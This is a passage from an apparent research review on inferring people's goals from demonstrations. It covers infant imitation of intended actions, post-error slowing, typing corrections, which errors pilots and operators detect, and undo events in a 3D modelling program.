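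They tested this with copies of Meltzoff's objects and two new demonstrations. In one, the infant saw the objects before and after the act, but a screen hid the act itself. In the other, the experimenter held the relevant parts about a centimetre apart for ten seconds and put them back. The dumbbell starts in one piece, so he held it still. The infants were about 19 months old in the first experiment and 17 months in the second, with ten in each group.

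| What the infants saw | Meltzoff | Huang and colleagues, first experiment | Huang and colleagues, second experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| The completed act | 76% | 76% | 70% |
| Three failed attempts | 80% | 54% | 44% |
| Before and after, with the act hidden | – | 48% | 39% |
| The parts held close together | – | – | 48% |
| Handling with no attempt | 20% | 25% | – |
| No demonstration | 24% | – | – |

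The figures are the share of trials on which infants completed the act within 20 seconds. In both of the later experiments, infants who had watched failed attempts did about as well as infants who had seen where the parts went but no attempt. Huang and colleagues also looked at each infant's first action. In the first experiment, 60% of first actions after a full demonstration were the completed act, compared with 32% after failed attempts and 26% after the hidden act. Huang and colleagues argue that if the infants had understood from the failures what the adult wanted, they should have gone straight to the completed act.

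This is a serious challenge, but groups of ten are too small to show that two conditions are equivalent. The infants Huang and colleagues tested also did much worse after failed attempts than Meltzoff's had, and the researchers could not rule out that they had run the procedure somewhat differently. They cite an earlier replication by Bellagamba and Tomasello in which 18-month-olds completed 72% of the acts after seeing failed attempts, and did less well after seeing only the end result. Twelve-month-olds seldom completed the acts after either demonstration.

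The mechanical device doesn't settle the dispute because Meltzoff used it only with the dumbbell, the one object that the explanation about parts coming close together doesn't cover. None of these experiments used a machine to drop beads beside a cylinder, a case that explanation does cover.

Sakkalou and colleagues tested the same infants on two different tasks. At 13 months, the infants watched an adult make a toy animal hop along a board, either into a house (or onto a tower) or to an empty spot. At 14 months, they took part in the experiment with the Greek words. Infants who picked out the adult's apparent goal in the first task tended to copy intended actions in the second, with a correlation of 0.46. A toy house has little to do with tone of voice, so the correlation is some evidence for a general ability to interpret what people are doing.

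The dispute matters less for a program learning a task than for a theory of infancy. If somebody clicks twice just outside the "Save" button, the program can infer the target from the person's persistence or from the lack of anything else nearby worth clicking, and it may as well use both. But the second clue fails when every option is usable. "Delete" and "Save attachment" are both working buttons, just as both parts of Carpenter's toys could be moved, and the infants with those toys needed a sign from the adult.

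### What a log of clicks leaves out

The program recording the clerk's screen captures very little of what helped these infants. It doesn't record the clerk's words, tone of voice or face. Infants seem able to use facial expressions from an early age. Sakkalou describes an experiment by Behne and colleagues in which an adult failed to hand over a toy, either teasing the infant with a smile or dropping the toy with a look of surprise and frustration. Infants of 9 months and older were more impatient with the teasing adult, while 6-month-olds reacted the same way to both.

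A log can show repeated attempts only if the recorder stores clicks that had no effect. Many recorders save only the commands that a program carried out, and a missed click produces no command. Accidental actions also tend to be a little quicker and jerkier than deliberate ones, but a log won't show this unless the recorder tracks the mouse between clicks.

A microphone would restore some of this information. In the invoice calculation, an audible "whoops" could indicate an accident, as the undo does. The experiments don't show how much weight to give it, because the adult in them announced every accident. A clerk working alone may say nothing after an accident, so silence would be weak evidence that an action was intended.

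### Needless steps that look deliberate

Children are far less selective about actions that look deliberate but achieve nothing. Psychologists call copying these actions overimitation. In a typical experiment, an adult taps a puzzle box with a stick before opening it, and preschool children tap it too, even when the box is transparent and they can see that the tapping does nothing.

Meltzoff found something similar in a control group. The adult had made arbitrary movements with the objects, such as pushing the ends of the dumbbell inwards, and nine of the ten infants copied at least one of them. On average they copied 2.6 of the five movements. Huang and colleagues used the same objects and found such copying in only about 10% of trials, but they counted only each infant's first two actions, whereas Meltzoff counted any action within the 20-second response period.

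Infants seem less likely to copy a manner of acting when they can see another purpose for it. In the toy-animal task that Sakkalou and colleagues used, infants mostly ignored the hopping when the animal ended up in a house. They put it in a house on 35% of trials and made it hop on 8%. With no house or tower on the board, 19% made it hop and only 3% moved it to the same place, apparently because they took the hopping itself to be the goal.

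A better-known result of this kind is now in doubt. In an experiment by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, which Sakkalou summarises, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light with her forehead. They used their own foreheads if her hands had been free, and their hands if she had been holding a blanket around herself. The usual interpretation was that infants copy an odd method only when the adult seems to have chosen it. Sakkalou cites a similar finding with 12-month-olds. But a press release from the Max-Planck-Gesellschaft, a German research organisation, describes a replication that traced the difference to a distraction during the demonstration.

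Copying steps that have no obvious purpose is often sensible. Meltzoff and Williamson (2013) give the example of infants who hold a toy telephone to their ear and talk into it, although nothing about the plastic object suggests doing so. Much of what adults do has no obvious purpose to a newcomer. A learner that skipped every step with no visible effect would skip the clerk's tick in the register, since the invoice gets filed and the email archived without it.

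The habit can extend to accidents. Three- and four-year-olds, unlike younger children, reproduce the misses in Meltzoff's task, and preschoolers shown the "There!" and "Whoops!" toys often copy the whole sequence, including the accident. They may be treating the accident as part of a game, since an adult who has the same mishap twice with the same toy, and says "Whoops!" in the same voice each time, looks as if she is doing it on purpose.

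### Confident and wrong

These experiments are good evidence that, by about 16 to 18 months, children give less weight to an action when the person marks it as an accident. Slips should be treated this way, since a slip is weak evidence of the person's goal. But in every experiment, the adult who acted deliberately also knew what she was doing, and on the infant's turn the intended action was always the one that made the toy work. No adult chose the wrong action because of a false belief about the toy and then said "There!" with satisfaction.

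The clerk who chose the April folder did the equivalent, so every cue the infants used would favour copying the choice. Overimitation gives some reason to expect that children would copy it, at least if they had no other way to know where the invoice belonged.

To recognise such a mistake and discount the April folder, a learner would also need to understand false beliefs. Meltzoff described what he was testing as closer to understanding desires than understanding beliefs. He noted a growing consensus that children do not understand beliefs as interpretations of the world, which can be false, until they are about three to five.

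## Pauses and corrections after errors in typing and reaction-time tasks

A log of clicks records their timing, though not tone of voice, so if people hesitate after doing something wrong, a learner could use the hesitation much as the infants used "Woops!". Psychologists have studied this mainly in reaction-time tasks, in which a person responds to each of a series of signals by pressing a button as quickly as possible. Each signal and its response make up a trial. People tend to respond more slowly on the trial after an error, which psychologists call post-error slowing. *How to measure post-error slowing* (Dutilh, van Ravenzwaaij and colleagues, 2012) traces interest in it to a 1966 article by the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt.

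The effect is small. In two experiments described below, students who took about half a second to answer were roughly 25 milliseconds (ms) slower after an error. Nobody could see that difference by watching, or find it in the clerk's log, which records whole seconds.

### Measuring the delay

The traditional measure is the average response time after errors minus the average response time after correct answers:

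$$\Delta_{\text{traditional}} = \overline{RT}_{\text{after errors}} - \overline{RT}_{\text{after correct answers}}$$

Nine of the 14 most-cited articles that measured the effect used this formula. Dutilh and colleagues showed that it can give badly wrong results when a person's performance drifts during the session. Suppose a clerk never slows down after an error, but answers in 500 ms with 5% errors in the morning and in 600 ms with 15% errors in the afternoon, over the same number of trials. Three quarters of the errors happen in the afternoon, so the average response takes 575 ms after an error and 547 ms after a correct answer. This 28 ms difference comes entirely from the drift, but the formula counts it as slowing after errors.

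Drift can also hide the effect. If the clerk starts slow and careful and becomes fast and careless, most of the errors fall in the fast period, and the responses after them look quick.

The solution is to compare each response after an error with the response just before the same error:

$$\Delta_{\text{robust}} = \text{average over all errors } E \text{ of } \big[RT(E+1) - RT(E-1)\big]$$

The two trials are close together in time, so slow drift affects both about equally. Dutilh and colleagues illustrated the difference with two elderly people who judged whether a cloud of dots was moving left or right. For one, the traditional measure gave 90 ms of slowing and the new measure gave none. For the other, the traditional measure gave 25 ms and the new one 88 ms. The researchers picked these two people to make the point, so the figures don't show how common such large discrepancies are.

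The new measure can also be inaccurate, because people often speed up in the trials leading to an error, so the response just before it may be unusually fast. Pfister and Foerster (2021), in *How to measure post-error slowing: The case of pre-error speeding*, reanalysed two datasets and concluded that the before-and-after comparison exaggerates the slowing for this reason. Derrfuss, Danielmeier and colleagues (2021), in *Unbiased post-error slowing in interference tasks*, found that both measures can be biased in tasks where distracting signals surround the one that matters. A program that looks for unusual pauses in office work would have all these problems, with far fewer errors to average over.

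### Caution or surprise

The most popular explanation for post-error slowing is that people become more careful. *Post-error slowing in sequential action* describes the usual version, in which an error leaves the right and wrong responses active together, and the person detects the conflict and needs more evidence before responding again. This should make the next response slower and more accurate.

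Notebaert, Houtman and colleagues (2009), in *Post-error slowing*, note that most studies had not observed the extra accuracy. One alternative explanation for the slowing is that whatever caused the error, such as a lapse of attention, continues into the next trial. Notebaert and colleagues proposed another, the orienting account, in which errors slow people because they are usually rare, and any rare event briefly draws attention away from the task.

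To separate these explanations, the researchers made errors common. Sixteen students saw coloured squares and pressed one of four buttons to indicate the colour. After every response, a letter on the screen showed whether they were right. To keep accuracy near one of three chosen levels, a program darkened the squares when a student did too well and brightened them when a student did too badly. Every student worked at all three levels.

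| Target accuracy | Accuracy reached | Correct responses after an error, compared with those after a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75.4% | 25 ms slower |
| 55% | 57.6% | 5 ms slower (not a reliable difference) |
| 35% | 40.1% | 50 ms faster |

When correct answers were rare, the students slowed down after being right. Neither caution nor a lingering problem predicts this. The squares tended to be darker after errors because the program needed several trials to adjust, but that would have slowed the students after errors at every level, so it can't explain the reversal.

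In a second experiment, with 16 other students, a meaningless tone replaced the letter. One pitch followed 75% of responses and another followed the remaining 25%. The students took 525 ms to respond after the rare tone and 516 ms after the common one. They slowed by about 25 ms after their own errors, which made up 9% of responses. So a rare sound unrelated to the task slowed them, though much less than an error did.

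*Goals rather than predictions determine the sense of agency* (2025) fits this pattern. Between 69% and 76% of people's movements were errors, and people did not slow down after them. In one of the two experiments, they started the next movement about 11 ms sooner after an error.

Caution remains a possible explanation for slowing after errors, however. *Testing theories of post-error slowing* (2012), another paper by Dutilh and others, used a very large dataset in which people decided whether strings of letters were words. The researchers fitted a model in which a person gathers noisy evidence until it reaches a threshold. The threshold rose after errors, as expected if people were being careful, and there was no sign of distraction.

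The two processes may happen one after the other. In *The Pupillary Orienting Response Predicts Adaptive Behavioral Adjustment after Errors*, Murphy, van Moort and Nieuwenhuis (2016) left long gaps between trials and measured how much people's pupils widened after an error, an automatic sign of orienting. The more the pupils widened, the more the person slowed down and the more likely the next answer was to be correct. Pfister and Foerster likewise describe disruption as strongest soon after an error, with useful adjustment gradually taking over. But in *People are more error-prone after committing an error* (2024), people still did worse after errors even when they had up to two seconds to respond.

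### How much one pause is worth

Interpreting a demonstration requires knowing when people pause, but it doesn't require settling this dispute. The experiment with the coloured squares implies that a pause marks an outcome the person did not expect. For a skilled clerk, who is nearly always right, such an outcome will often be an error. But a trainee who has failed to save the file five times may pause because the sixth attempt worked. A learner that treated every pause as a sign of error would then discard the only successful attempt.

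The size of the effect is a further problem. Suppose that the gaps between a clerk's actions vary around their average with a standard deviation of 100 ms, that an error lengthens the next gap by 25 ms on average, and that both sets of gaps follow a bell curve. These figures are for illustration, and real gaps have a longer tail. If the learner sees a gap 100 ms longer than usual, the odds of an error rise by a factor of

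$$\exp\!\left(\frac{25 \times (100 - 12.5)}{100^2}\right) \approx 1.24$$

In the invoice calculation, an undo multiplied the odds of a slip by 140. A single small pause therefore provides almost no evidence compared with a correction. Pauses become useful when they recur many times, for example if twenty clerks all slow down slightly after the same button.

The learner could better interpret a clerk's pauses by comparing them with that clerk's own past work rather than with an average over all clerks. *Errors Disrupt Subsequent Early Attentional Processes* reports that how much a person slows down after an error is fairly stable across repeated tests, and that people who make fewer errors slow down more after each one.

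### What the fingers did and what the typists believed

If slowing depends on surprise, the person presumably has to notice the error. Notebaert and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Sander Nieuwenhuis and others in which people slowed down only after errors they were aware of. Typing is more complicated, because a typist can detect an error through the fingers or by looking at the screen.

Gordon Logan and Matthew Crump, psychologists at Vanderbilt University, made these two sources conflict in a 2010 study. Their volunteers typed more than 40 words a minute using all their fingers. According to Science News' *The fingers don't lie*, a computer program inserted errors into about 6% of the words on the screen, such as "swaet" for "sweat", and secretly corrected about 45% of the typists' real errors.

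The typists' fingers slowed down after real errors, including those the program had already corrected on the screen, but not after errors the program had inserted. Yet most typists took credit for the program's corrections and accepted its errors as their own, as National Geographic's *Two ways of spotting mistakes while typing* reports. When Logan and Crump eventually asked them outright whether they had noticed the computer sometimes correcting their errors, about 20% had still noticed nothing odd.

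The inserted errors were rare, so a simple version of the orienting account would predict slowing after them too. Perhaps skilled typists pay little attention to the screen until a word is finished. They may also have briefly felt a real error and then changed their minds when they saw the word spelled correctly, in which case the slowing did involve a kind of awareness. The experiment does show that the timing of a person's keystrokes can correctly indicate whether they made an error even when their later account is wrong.

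People can also fail to notice their own corrections. In *Correction Without Consciousness in Complex Tasks*, Pinet and Nozari (2022) collected 14,841 typing errors in two online experiments. People heard a word of seven or eight letters, had 1.8 seconds to type it, and then said whether they had made an error, even one they had fixed. In the first experiment, they reported no error on 19% of the trials where they had pressed Backspace. In the second, which had clearer questions, the figure was 10%. Pinet and Nozari also asked people who had pressed Backspace but denied an error whether they had tried to correct anything, and 61% of the time they said no.

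Pinet and Nozari argue that forgetting does not explain why people left some corrections unreported. People forget the middle of a sequence most easily, but the unreported corrections were no more common in the middle of words than elsewhere. This is reasonable evidence, although it assumes that people remember corrections in the same way as they remember letters.

These findings limit the earlier suggestion that researchers could check what an undo means by asking users what they were doing. People should be able to explain why they moved an invoice to another folder, but they may sincerely deny having corrected a letter. In the second experiment, participants also claimed 825 corrections on trials where they had never pressed Backspace. For very small actions, the log is more reliable than users' accounts, provided it stores the keystrokes themselves and not only the final text.

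### How often typists correct themselves

The largest set of figures comes from *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018), which recorded 168,960 volunteers as they each copied 15 English sentences on a physical keyboard. Most people corrected most of their errors. Backspace and Delete made up 6.3% of all keypresses, and the finished sentences differed from the originals by only 1.17% of their characters.

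| | All typists | Fastest 10% | Slowest 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keypresses that were Backspace or Delete | 6.3% | 3.4% | 9.1% |
| Errors left in the text | 1.17% | 0.71% | 1.78% |
| Average gap between keypresses | 239 ms | 122 ms | 481 ms |

The last row shows why a learner can't use one fixed definition of a pause. A gap of 400 ms is quick for the slowest typists and more than three times the normal gap for the fastest. Timing error from the recording equipment matters too. Dhakal and colleagues expected their timestamps to be accurate to within 10 to 15 ms on an ordinary computer, and an error that large would be half the slowing found in the reaction-time experiments.

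The volunteers were copying text, so they had no reason to delete a word to improve the wording, and nearly all their deletions must have been repairs. People writing emails delete both to fix slips and to change their wording. Copying tasks therefore cannot measure how often people reverse actions that were not slips, and the invoice calculation showed that the learner's conclusion depends heavily on that rate. Backspace counts also miss text that people select with the mouse and overwrite.

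On phones, software makes corrections harder to interpret. *A glimpse of mobile text entry errors and corrective behaviour* (Komninos, 2018) cites a study of everyday phone use in which 8.9% of keystrokes were backspaces, and people with autocorrect switched on used the key more than people without it. Some of them were presumably undoing the software's changes. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019) reports that 37,370 volunteers who copied sentences on phones had an uncorrected error rate of 2.3%, about twice the rate on physical keyboards.

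Typists correct only the errors they recognise. *Errors in Imagined and Executed Typing* distinguishes motor errors, where the typist intends the right text but moves a finger wrongly, from planning errors, where the typist intends the wrong text. A motor error is a slip. A planning error can be closer to a mistake, since someone who believes that "accomodate" is the correct spelling will type it smoothly and see nothing to correct.

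### Pauses before an action

For each gap between actions in a log, the learner has to decide whether it relates to the action before it or the one after. If it relates to the earlier action, it may reflect surprise at the result. If it relates to the later one, the person may have been in doubt, but they may equally have been reading, planning or waiting for the program.

In the clerk's recording, the longest gap is the nine seconds between saving the attachment and typing the amount. The clerk had no doubts about the folder and was probably looking for the amount on the invoice, but a learner looking for signs of error could mistake the pause for one because it directly follows the filing mistake. The shortest gap is the one second between the accidental "Delete" and the "Undo". Post-error slowing describes people who carry on with the next trial, whereas a person who stops to repair a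 slip may do so at once.

Hesitation predicts errors in some tasks. In Pinet and Nozari's typing experiments, people waited an average of 392 ms before the first keystroke of a word they mistyped, compared with 318 ms for a word they typed correctly, probably because some words were harder to recognise or spell. In simple reaction-time tasks, by contrast, people often speed up before an error. So a slow start is a warning sign when people have to work something out, while a fast one is a warning sign when they already know what to do. This resembles Reason's distinction between knowledge-based and skill-based performance, although the experiments weren't designed to test it.

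Hesitant movement is ambiguous even to someone watching it. In *Dance2Hesitate*, Bangalore Raghu, Soukhovei and colleagues (2026) built a dataset for designing robots that people can understand. They asked dancers to show different degrees of hesitancy, partly by guiding a robot arm towards a tower of wooden blocks. They note that observers may read a pause or slow approach as caution, uncertainty or deference in one setting and as a malfunction in another. The recordings show how people express hesitation on request, so they can't be used to estimate how often a real pause means doubt.

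To decide which action a pause relates to, a learner can look at what the person does next. If they reverse their last action, the pause was probably about that action. The learner can also compare the same point in other recordings. If every clerk takes nine seconds before typing an amount, the pause is a normal part of the task.

### When people interrupt a robot

The timing of a correction can also carry information about a person's goal. Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald (2026), in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing*, tested this with 120 people who supervised a robot arm as it put shapes into coloured holes. The researchers programmed the robot to sometimes head for the wrong hole or slightly miss the right one. Participants were correcting the robot's errors rather than their own, and could take hold of the gripper and move it at any time. They made 3,585 corrections in 7,435 attempts.

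Wang and colleagues first trained a model to predict when someone would intervene, given the robot's movement and a supposed goal. They then turned the prediction round with Bayes' rule:

$$P(g \mid t_c, \xi) \;\propto\; P(t_c \mid g, \xi)$$

Here $g$ is a possible goal position, $t_c$ is the moment of the correction and $\xi$ is the robot's planned path. All goals start equally likely. If the arm is heading straight for the red hole when someone grabs it, red becomes a less likely goal, because a person who wanted red would have had little reason to interfere.

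The start of a correction also shows where the person grasped the gripper and which way they first pushed it. Adding the timing to this information improved the estimate of the goal when the analysis excluded corrections that began in the last tenth of the robot's path. When it included them, adding the timing made the estimate worse. In that last tenth, the gripper was often close to the goal, so its position already indicated the goal well.

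Wang and colleagues also tried to infer the finer constraint, the exact range of positions from which a shape would drop into its hole. They used the point where the person let go of the gripper, which was usually very near the right place, and the timing added nothing. They suggest that timing might still help in a more complicated task, but they have not tested this.

Their model of when people intervene used seven features of the robot's movement, such as how directly it was heading for the goal. It predicted interventions better than a version of the random-noise model that used only path efficiency. Earlier work by the same group found that people step in sooner, and sometimes needlessly, when a robot seems more competent. An early correction may therefore reflect the person's expectations of the robot as well as the task.

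Applying these results directly to the clerk would be risky. Someone supervising a robot is watching for errors and chooses when to act, while someone who clicks the wrong button has to notice the slip in the middle of other work. A quick undo might suggest a slip, and a late one might suggest that the clerk has discovered a mistake, but the robot study did not test this. The table lists how a learner might interpret each sign and the other causes it would have to consider.

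| Sign | What it suggests | What else produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Next action slower by tens of milliseconds | The person noticed an unexpected result, often their own slip | A rare sound or message, an unexpected success, tiredness |
| Quick Backspace or undo, then a different action | A slip, with the replacement showing what the person meant | A change of mind, or repair of something the software did |
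| Long pause, then a reversal | The person checked the result and found an error, possibly a mistake | New information, or a comparison of two options |
| Long pause before an action | Doubt about what to do | Reading, planning, an interruption, a slow program |
| Unusually fast run of actions | Less caution and a higher risk of slips | Practice, or an easy part of the task |
| Early interruption of a robot | The robot's path does not suit the person's goal | High expectations of the robot, or needless help |
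| No pause and no correction | The person meant the action | A slip nobody noticed, or a mistake made with confidence |

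## Which errors pilots and operators notice themselves

People correct only the errors they notice. An action that a clerk leaves uncorrected is probably right if the clerk would notice almost any error, but the lack of a correction is much weaker evidence if the clerk usually misses some kinds of error. Researchers have used diaries, laboratory tasks, pilots' incident reports and simulated control-room emergencies to find out which errors people miss.

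### Comparing what happened with what was expected

Norman argues that a person can notice a slip only if some mental process compares what they expected with what happened and finds a difference. The comparison is difficult because intentions and actions are specified at different levels. A driver intends to get home, but the action at a given moment is to move the right hand down and the left hand up. The intention to get home doesn't determine whether that movement is correct. Norman therefore proposes that people run many comparisons at once. In speech, one process would check pitch and loudness, another the choice of word and another the meaning.

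People can miss their own errors if they check at the wrong level. One driver wanted a passenger to adjust the right-hand mirror but said "window". The confused passenger asked what to do, and the driver kept repeating "window" through several exchanges. Norman suggests that the driver was checking only the pronunciation, which was correct.

His collection includes slips that people noticed at different times. One person stopped just before pouring tea into an open tomato can beside the teacup. Another said "Rockebrothers" and immediately changed it to "Rockefeller Brothers". A third poured orange juice into a coffee mug, drank it, and noticed only when they went to pour coffee and found the remains of the juice. Someone telling a water-skiing story said another "car" had almost hit the skier, and doubted the listener who pointed out the slip until a second listener agreed.

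Forgotten steps are harder to notice than wrong actions. A person who has forgotten both the step and the intention behind it has nothing to compare with what they did. With a mistake, the person can compare the two but finds no difference, as when a clerk wrongly decides to choose "April" and then chooses it.

### How people find out

*Detection of Everyday Errors* (Sellen, 1994) uses a diary study of nearly 600 errors to classify how people realise they have gone wrong. *Prospective issues for error detection* (Blavier, Rouy and colleagues, 2005) explains Sellen's categories with examples. Alexander's master's thesis, *Error Types and Related Error Detection Processes in the Aviation Domain* (1998), gives the shares that Sellen reported in 1990 from the diaries of 75 people.

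| How the person found out | Example | Share of errors |
|---|---|---|
| From the action itself | A typist knows a finger hit the wrong key without looking at the screen | 11.2% |
| From the outcome | Juice turns up in the coffee mug | 39.5% |
| Something blocked the next step | The wrong key won't open the door | 7.6% |
| Another person pointed it out | A listener objects to the "car" | 15.6% |
| Lapses, which Sellen treated separately | Something reminds the person of a forgotten errand | 26.2% |

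As Blavier and colleagues explain, a slip conflicts with the person's intention, so they can catch it from the action or from the outcome. A mistake matches the intention, so they can't catch it from the action. To catch it from the outcome, they must have expected a particular result, be able to see the actual one, be paying attention, and connect the surprise with what they did. The clerk with the April folder has no such surprise, because the bad outcome is a bill missing from the March folder, which a colleague may discover weeks later.

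Diaries can't show how often people miss their errors, because nobody can write down an error that no one noticed. The 15.6% is therefore a poor guide to how often people need somebody else's help.

### Detection rates when someone else is counting

Laboratory studies avoid this problem if the researchers know the right answers. Alexander describes a 1984 study by Carl Martin Allwood in which 16 people thought aloud while solving two statistics problems. They caught 87% of their errors of execution, which resemble slips, but only 52% of their errors in choosing a method, which resemble mistakes.

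The gap is sometimes narrower. In 1987, Antonio Rizzo and colleagues gave 16 people tasks in a computer database, and the participants noticed 1,097 of their 1,277 errors. In one version of the experiment, they missed 16% of their slips and lapses, 14% of their rule-based mistakes and 18% of their knowledge-based ones. In the other, they missed 5%, 6% and 32%. They usually recognised slips suddenly, but more often caught knowledge-based mistakes because a result looked odd. A database search that returns the wrong item gives the user an odd result to notice, whereas filing an invoice in the wrong month does not.

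Office workers may notice an even larger share of their errors. Zapf and colleagues (1994), in *Error-Detection, Task Characteristics, and Some Consequences for Software-Design*, found that computer users in a field study detected 96.5% of their errors, a higher rate than in two laboratory experiments with word processing. But observers can count an undetected error only if they recognise it, and one who didn't know the firm's filing rule would have seen nothing wrong with "April".

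By contrast, the nurses in a 1962 hospital study by Barker, which Alexander also summarises, noticed none of their errors. An observer recorded 93 errors by nine nurses giving out medicines. The most common error, at 37%, was not giving a dose in time, which leaves no visible sign.

### What pilots reported

Alexander's own study used reports from the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA and the American aviation regulator set up in 1975. Pilots report incidents voluntarily and in confidence. Reporting within ten days can also spare them a penalty for breaking a rule unintentionally.

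Alexander reviewed 1,091 reports on commercial passenger flights and kept 245. She dropped deliberate violations, reports from outside the cockpit, reports that described no specific error, and many that didn't explain how the error was discovered. Two researchers classified each remaining report separately, then discussed their disagreements until they agreed.

| | Slips | Lapses | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
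| Example | A captain means to set 8,000 feet and enters 3,000 | A distracted captain forgets to level off at 10,000 feet | A captain lands hard after waiting for height callouts that don't occur in a fast descent |
| Share of reports | 20% | 41% | 39% |
| Caught by the pilot who made the error | 14% | 26% | 19% |
| Caught by the other crew member | 26% | 16% | 22% |
| Caught by air traffic control | 60% | 52% | 56% |
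| Caught by other ground staff | 0% | 6% | 3% |

The differences between the three kinds of error in who caught them were not statistically significant. Controllers caught more than half of each kind.

Of 88 flights that strayed from their altitude, 17 involved a slip, 42 a lapse and 29 a mistake. A learner that saw only the altitude record could not have told which kind of error each flight involved.

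Pilots mostly receive their goals from the ground, so controllers can catch mistakes that pilots can't. A pilot who mishears an instruction and follows the misheard version sees the aircraft do what they intended. The controller knows the real instruction and the aircraft's position, and can compare them. In the office, only somebody who knows the firm's rule and looks in the April folder can make the same comparison.

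When the crew caught a lapse themselves, they most often did so through a routine check (47% of cases). The correction may therefore come long after the missed step. A clerk who forgets to tick an invoice on Tuesday might tick it during a weekly check of the register on Friday, so a recording of Tuesday's work would not show the correction.

Pilots caught 12 of their 24 knowledge-based errors but only 3 of 29 rule-based ones. Alexander suggests that someone applying a familiar rule feels sure of it and doesn't look for contrary evidence, while someone working out a new problem is less certain and checks the result. The numbers are small, but they fit Reason's account of rule-based mistakes. If this explanation is right, the people who perform a wrong procedure most fluently are the least likely to correct it.

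### Why slips look rare in the reports

These figures seem to contradict the laboratory results. Pilots apparently make few slips and catch only 14% of them, whereas Allwood's participants caught 87% of their execution errors. Alexander attributes the difference to pilots correcting most slips before anything worth reporting happens.

Suppose pilots make 1,000 slips and 200 mistakes, and immediately catch 95% of the slips and half of the mistakes. That leaves 50 slips and 100 mistakes to report, so mistakes look twice as common as slips when they were actually a fifth as common. If the pilots later catch 7 of those 50 slips, the detection rate in the reports will be 14%, even though the pilots caught 957 of the 1,000 slips.

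*Behind Human Error* (Woods, Johannesen and colleagues, 1994) cites Jens Rasmussen's general point that incident reports count only the errors that nobody caught in time. Other studies make this plausible. In 1947, Fitts and Jones found that pilots often noticed a misread instrument or a wrong control before any harm resulted, according to Woods and Cook's *Perspectives on Human Error*. Barker's study estimated that one hospital had about 51,000 medication errors a year, compared with 36 filed reports.

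Alexander's data can't prove the explanation, because the reports would look similar if pilots made few slips. The controllers' share is also large partly because pilots have the strongest reason to file a report, and so seek protection from a penalty, when a controller has already seen the violation.

Knowing the outcome may also have biased the coding, because the researchers had to infer what a pilot intended from an account of something that went wrong. Woods and Cook describe an experiment in which anaesthetists tended to judge other anaesthetists' care substandard when the outcome was bad, but acceptable when the same care had a neutral outcome. Two coders who both know how a flight ended may share this bias, so their agreement would not rule it out.

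### Fresh eyes in the control room

The contrast between slips and mistakes is sharper in emergencies, where operators have to work out what is wrong with a plant while its condition is changing. David Woods analysed simulated control-room emergencies in 1984. According to Blavier and colleagues, he found that operators easily detected their own errors of execution, but it took an outsider to identify a wrong diagnosis. Woods and colleagues report a similar result from a 1987 review of real and simulated emergencies at nuclear power plants. Wrong assessments were corrected mainly by other crew members who came to the situation with a fresh view.

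Woods and colleagues attribute many uncorrected diagnoses to fixation, in which people keep their first assessment despite evidence against it. That assessment is usually reasonable given the information available at the time. But it affects how operators interpret later information, so they may explain away a reading that would puzzle a newcomer.

They describe three patterns of fixated behaviour, which would leave different traces in a log. Some operators jump between explanations without considering the right one, and their actions look incoherent. Others stick to one idea and repeat the same action or recheck the same reading even though nothing improves. A third group decides that everything is fine and doesn't react to the warnings, so their log looks like normal work.

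The infants who watched an adult miss a button three times could infer what he was trying to do. An operator who tries the same remedy three times also reveals a goal, but the remedy may be wrong for the fault. A learner should therefore pay more attention to what the crew does differently after somebody new arrives than to what it repeats.

An undetected error can look reasonable, as one case from an operating theatre shows. A heart patient's blood pressure fell because a pump was delivering too much of a drug that lowers it. The doctors switched the pump off, but a path for the fluid stayed open and the drug kept flowing. The display showed that no drug was being delivered, so they ruled the pump out as the cause. They treated the low pressure correctly and the patient came to no harm. They noticed the drug bag, by then nearly empty, only when they were hanging another bag on the same stand.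 A recording of the pump's controls would have shown the doctors switching the pump off, which was a sensible action, and never reversing it.

Woods and colleagues caution against assuming that fixated people ignored obvious clues. Control rooms and operating theatres produce many false alarms, and a practitioner who reconsidered everything after each alarm would never form a coherent picture.

### How much to conclude from an uncorrected action

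The value of a missing correction depends on how likely the person was to correct the error if there was one. Let $d$ be the probability that they would have corrected a wrong action, and $u$ the probability that they would have reversed a right one. When no correction follows, the odds that the action was right are multiplied by

$$\frac{1-u}{1-d}$$

If $u$ is 0.005, as in the invoice calculation, and people correct every error they detect, the odds rise by a factor of about 7.7 with Allwood's detection rate for errors of execution (0.87) and 2.1 with his rate for errors of method (0.52). If people catch only a tenth of a certain kind of mistake, the factor is 1.1, which is almost no evidence. So a missing correction is fairly good evidence against a slip but poor evidence against a mistake.

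In the invoice calculation, the absence of an undo also made a slip much less likely but hardly changed the probability of a mistake.

A high overall detection rate, like the 96.5% in the field study, offers limited reassurance because it averages all kinds of error. Whether people notice an error affects both whether pilots report it and whether it stays uncorrected in a recording. In the illustration with 1,000 slips and 200 mistakes, two thirds of the errors that remained were mistakes. Mistakes are the errors most likely to mislead a learner, because the demonstrator did them on purpose and saw no reason to undo them.

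One remedy is to keep following the work after the demonstrator has finished. Blavier and colleagues cite a 1997 study which found that outsiders catch an error more easily if they are experts and if the error is a mistake rather than a slip. In May, a bookkeeper might move the invoice from "April" to "March", a correction the clerk could not have made. A recording that stops when the clerk archives the email will not include that correction.

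## Undo and erase in a 3D modelling program

Undo is the clearest correction that a screen recorder can capture, but the log doesn't show why someone used it. The clerk who undid "Delete" had clicked the wrong button. Someone else might use undo because a plan has failed, they were only trying something out, or they now want a different result. Researchers have to ask people why they undid something.

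In *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (2009), Akers, Simpson and colleagues studied users of Google SketchUp, a program for building three-dimensional models of things like houses and furniture, to find a cheap way of detecting faults in the software. SketchUp offers too many ways to build a model for anyone to list the correct sequences and look for departures from them, so the researchers looked for signs of failure instead. They chose undo and erase because people use both often and both are easy to log.

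### Linking each undo to an explanation

The researchers analysed data from 35 of the 43 people in the main experiment. They excluded three people whose microphones failed, three who had been paired with the experimenter, one who ran out of time and one who was too lost to answer the questions. Of the 35, ten had never used SketchUp and seven called themselves experts. The paper's total of 70 participants includes 27 people from earlier pilots.

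After some training and practice, each person had 15 minutes to build either a bridge with four identical legs or a room 10 feet high with a doorway of 6 feet 3 inches. The researchers made the goals this precise because people who could design whatever they liked might have undone things to suit a new goal.

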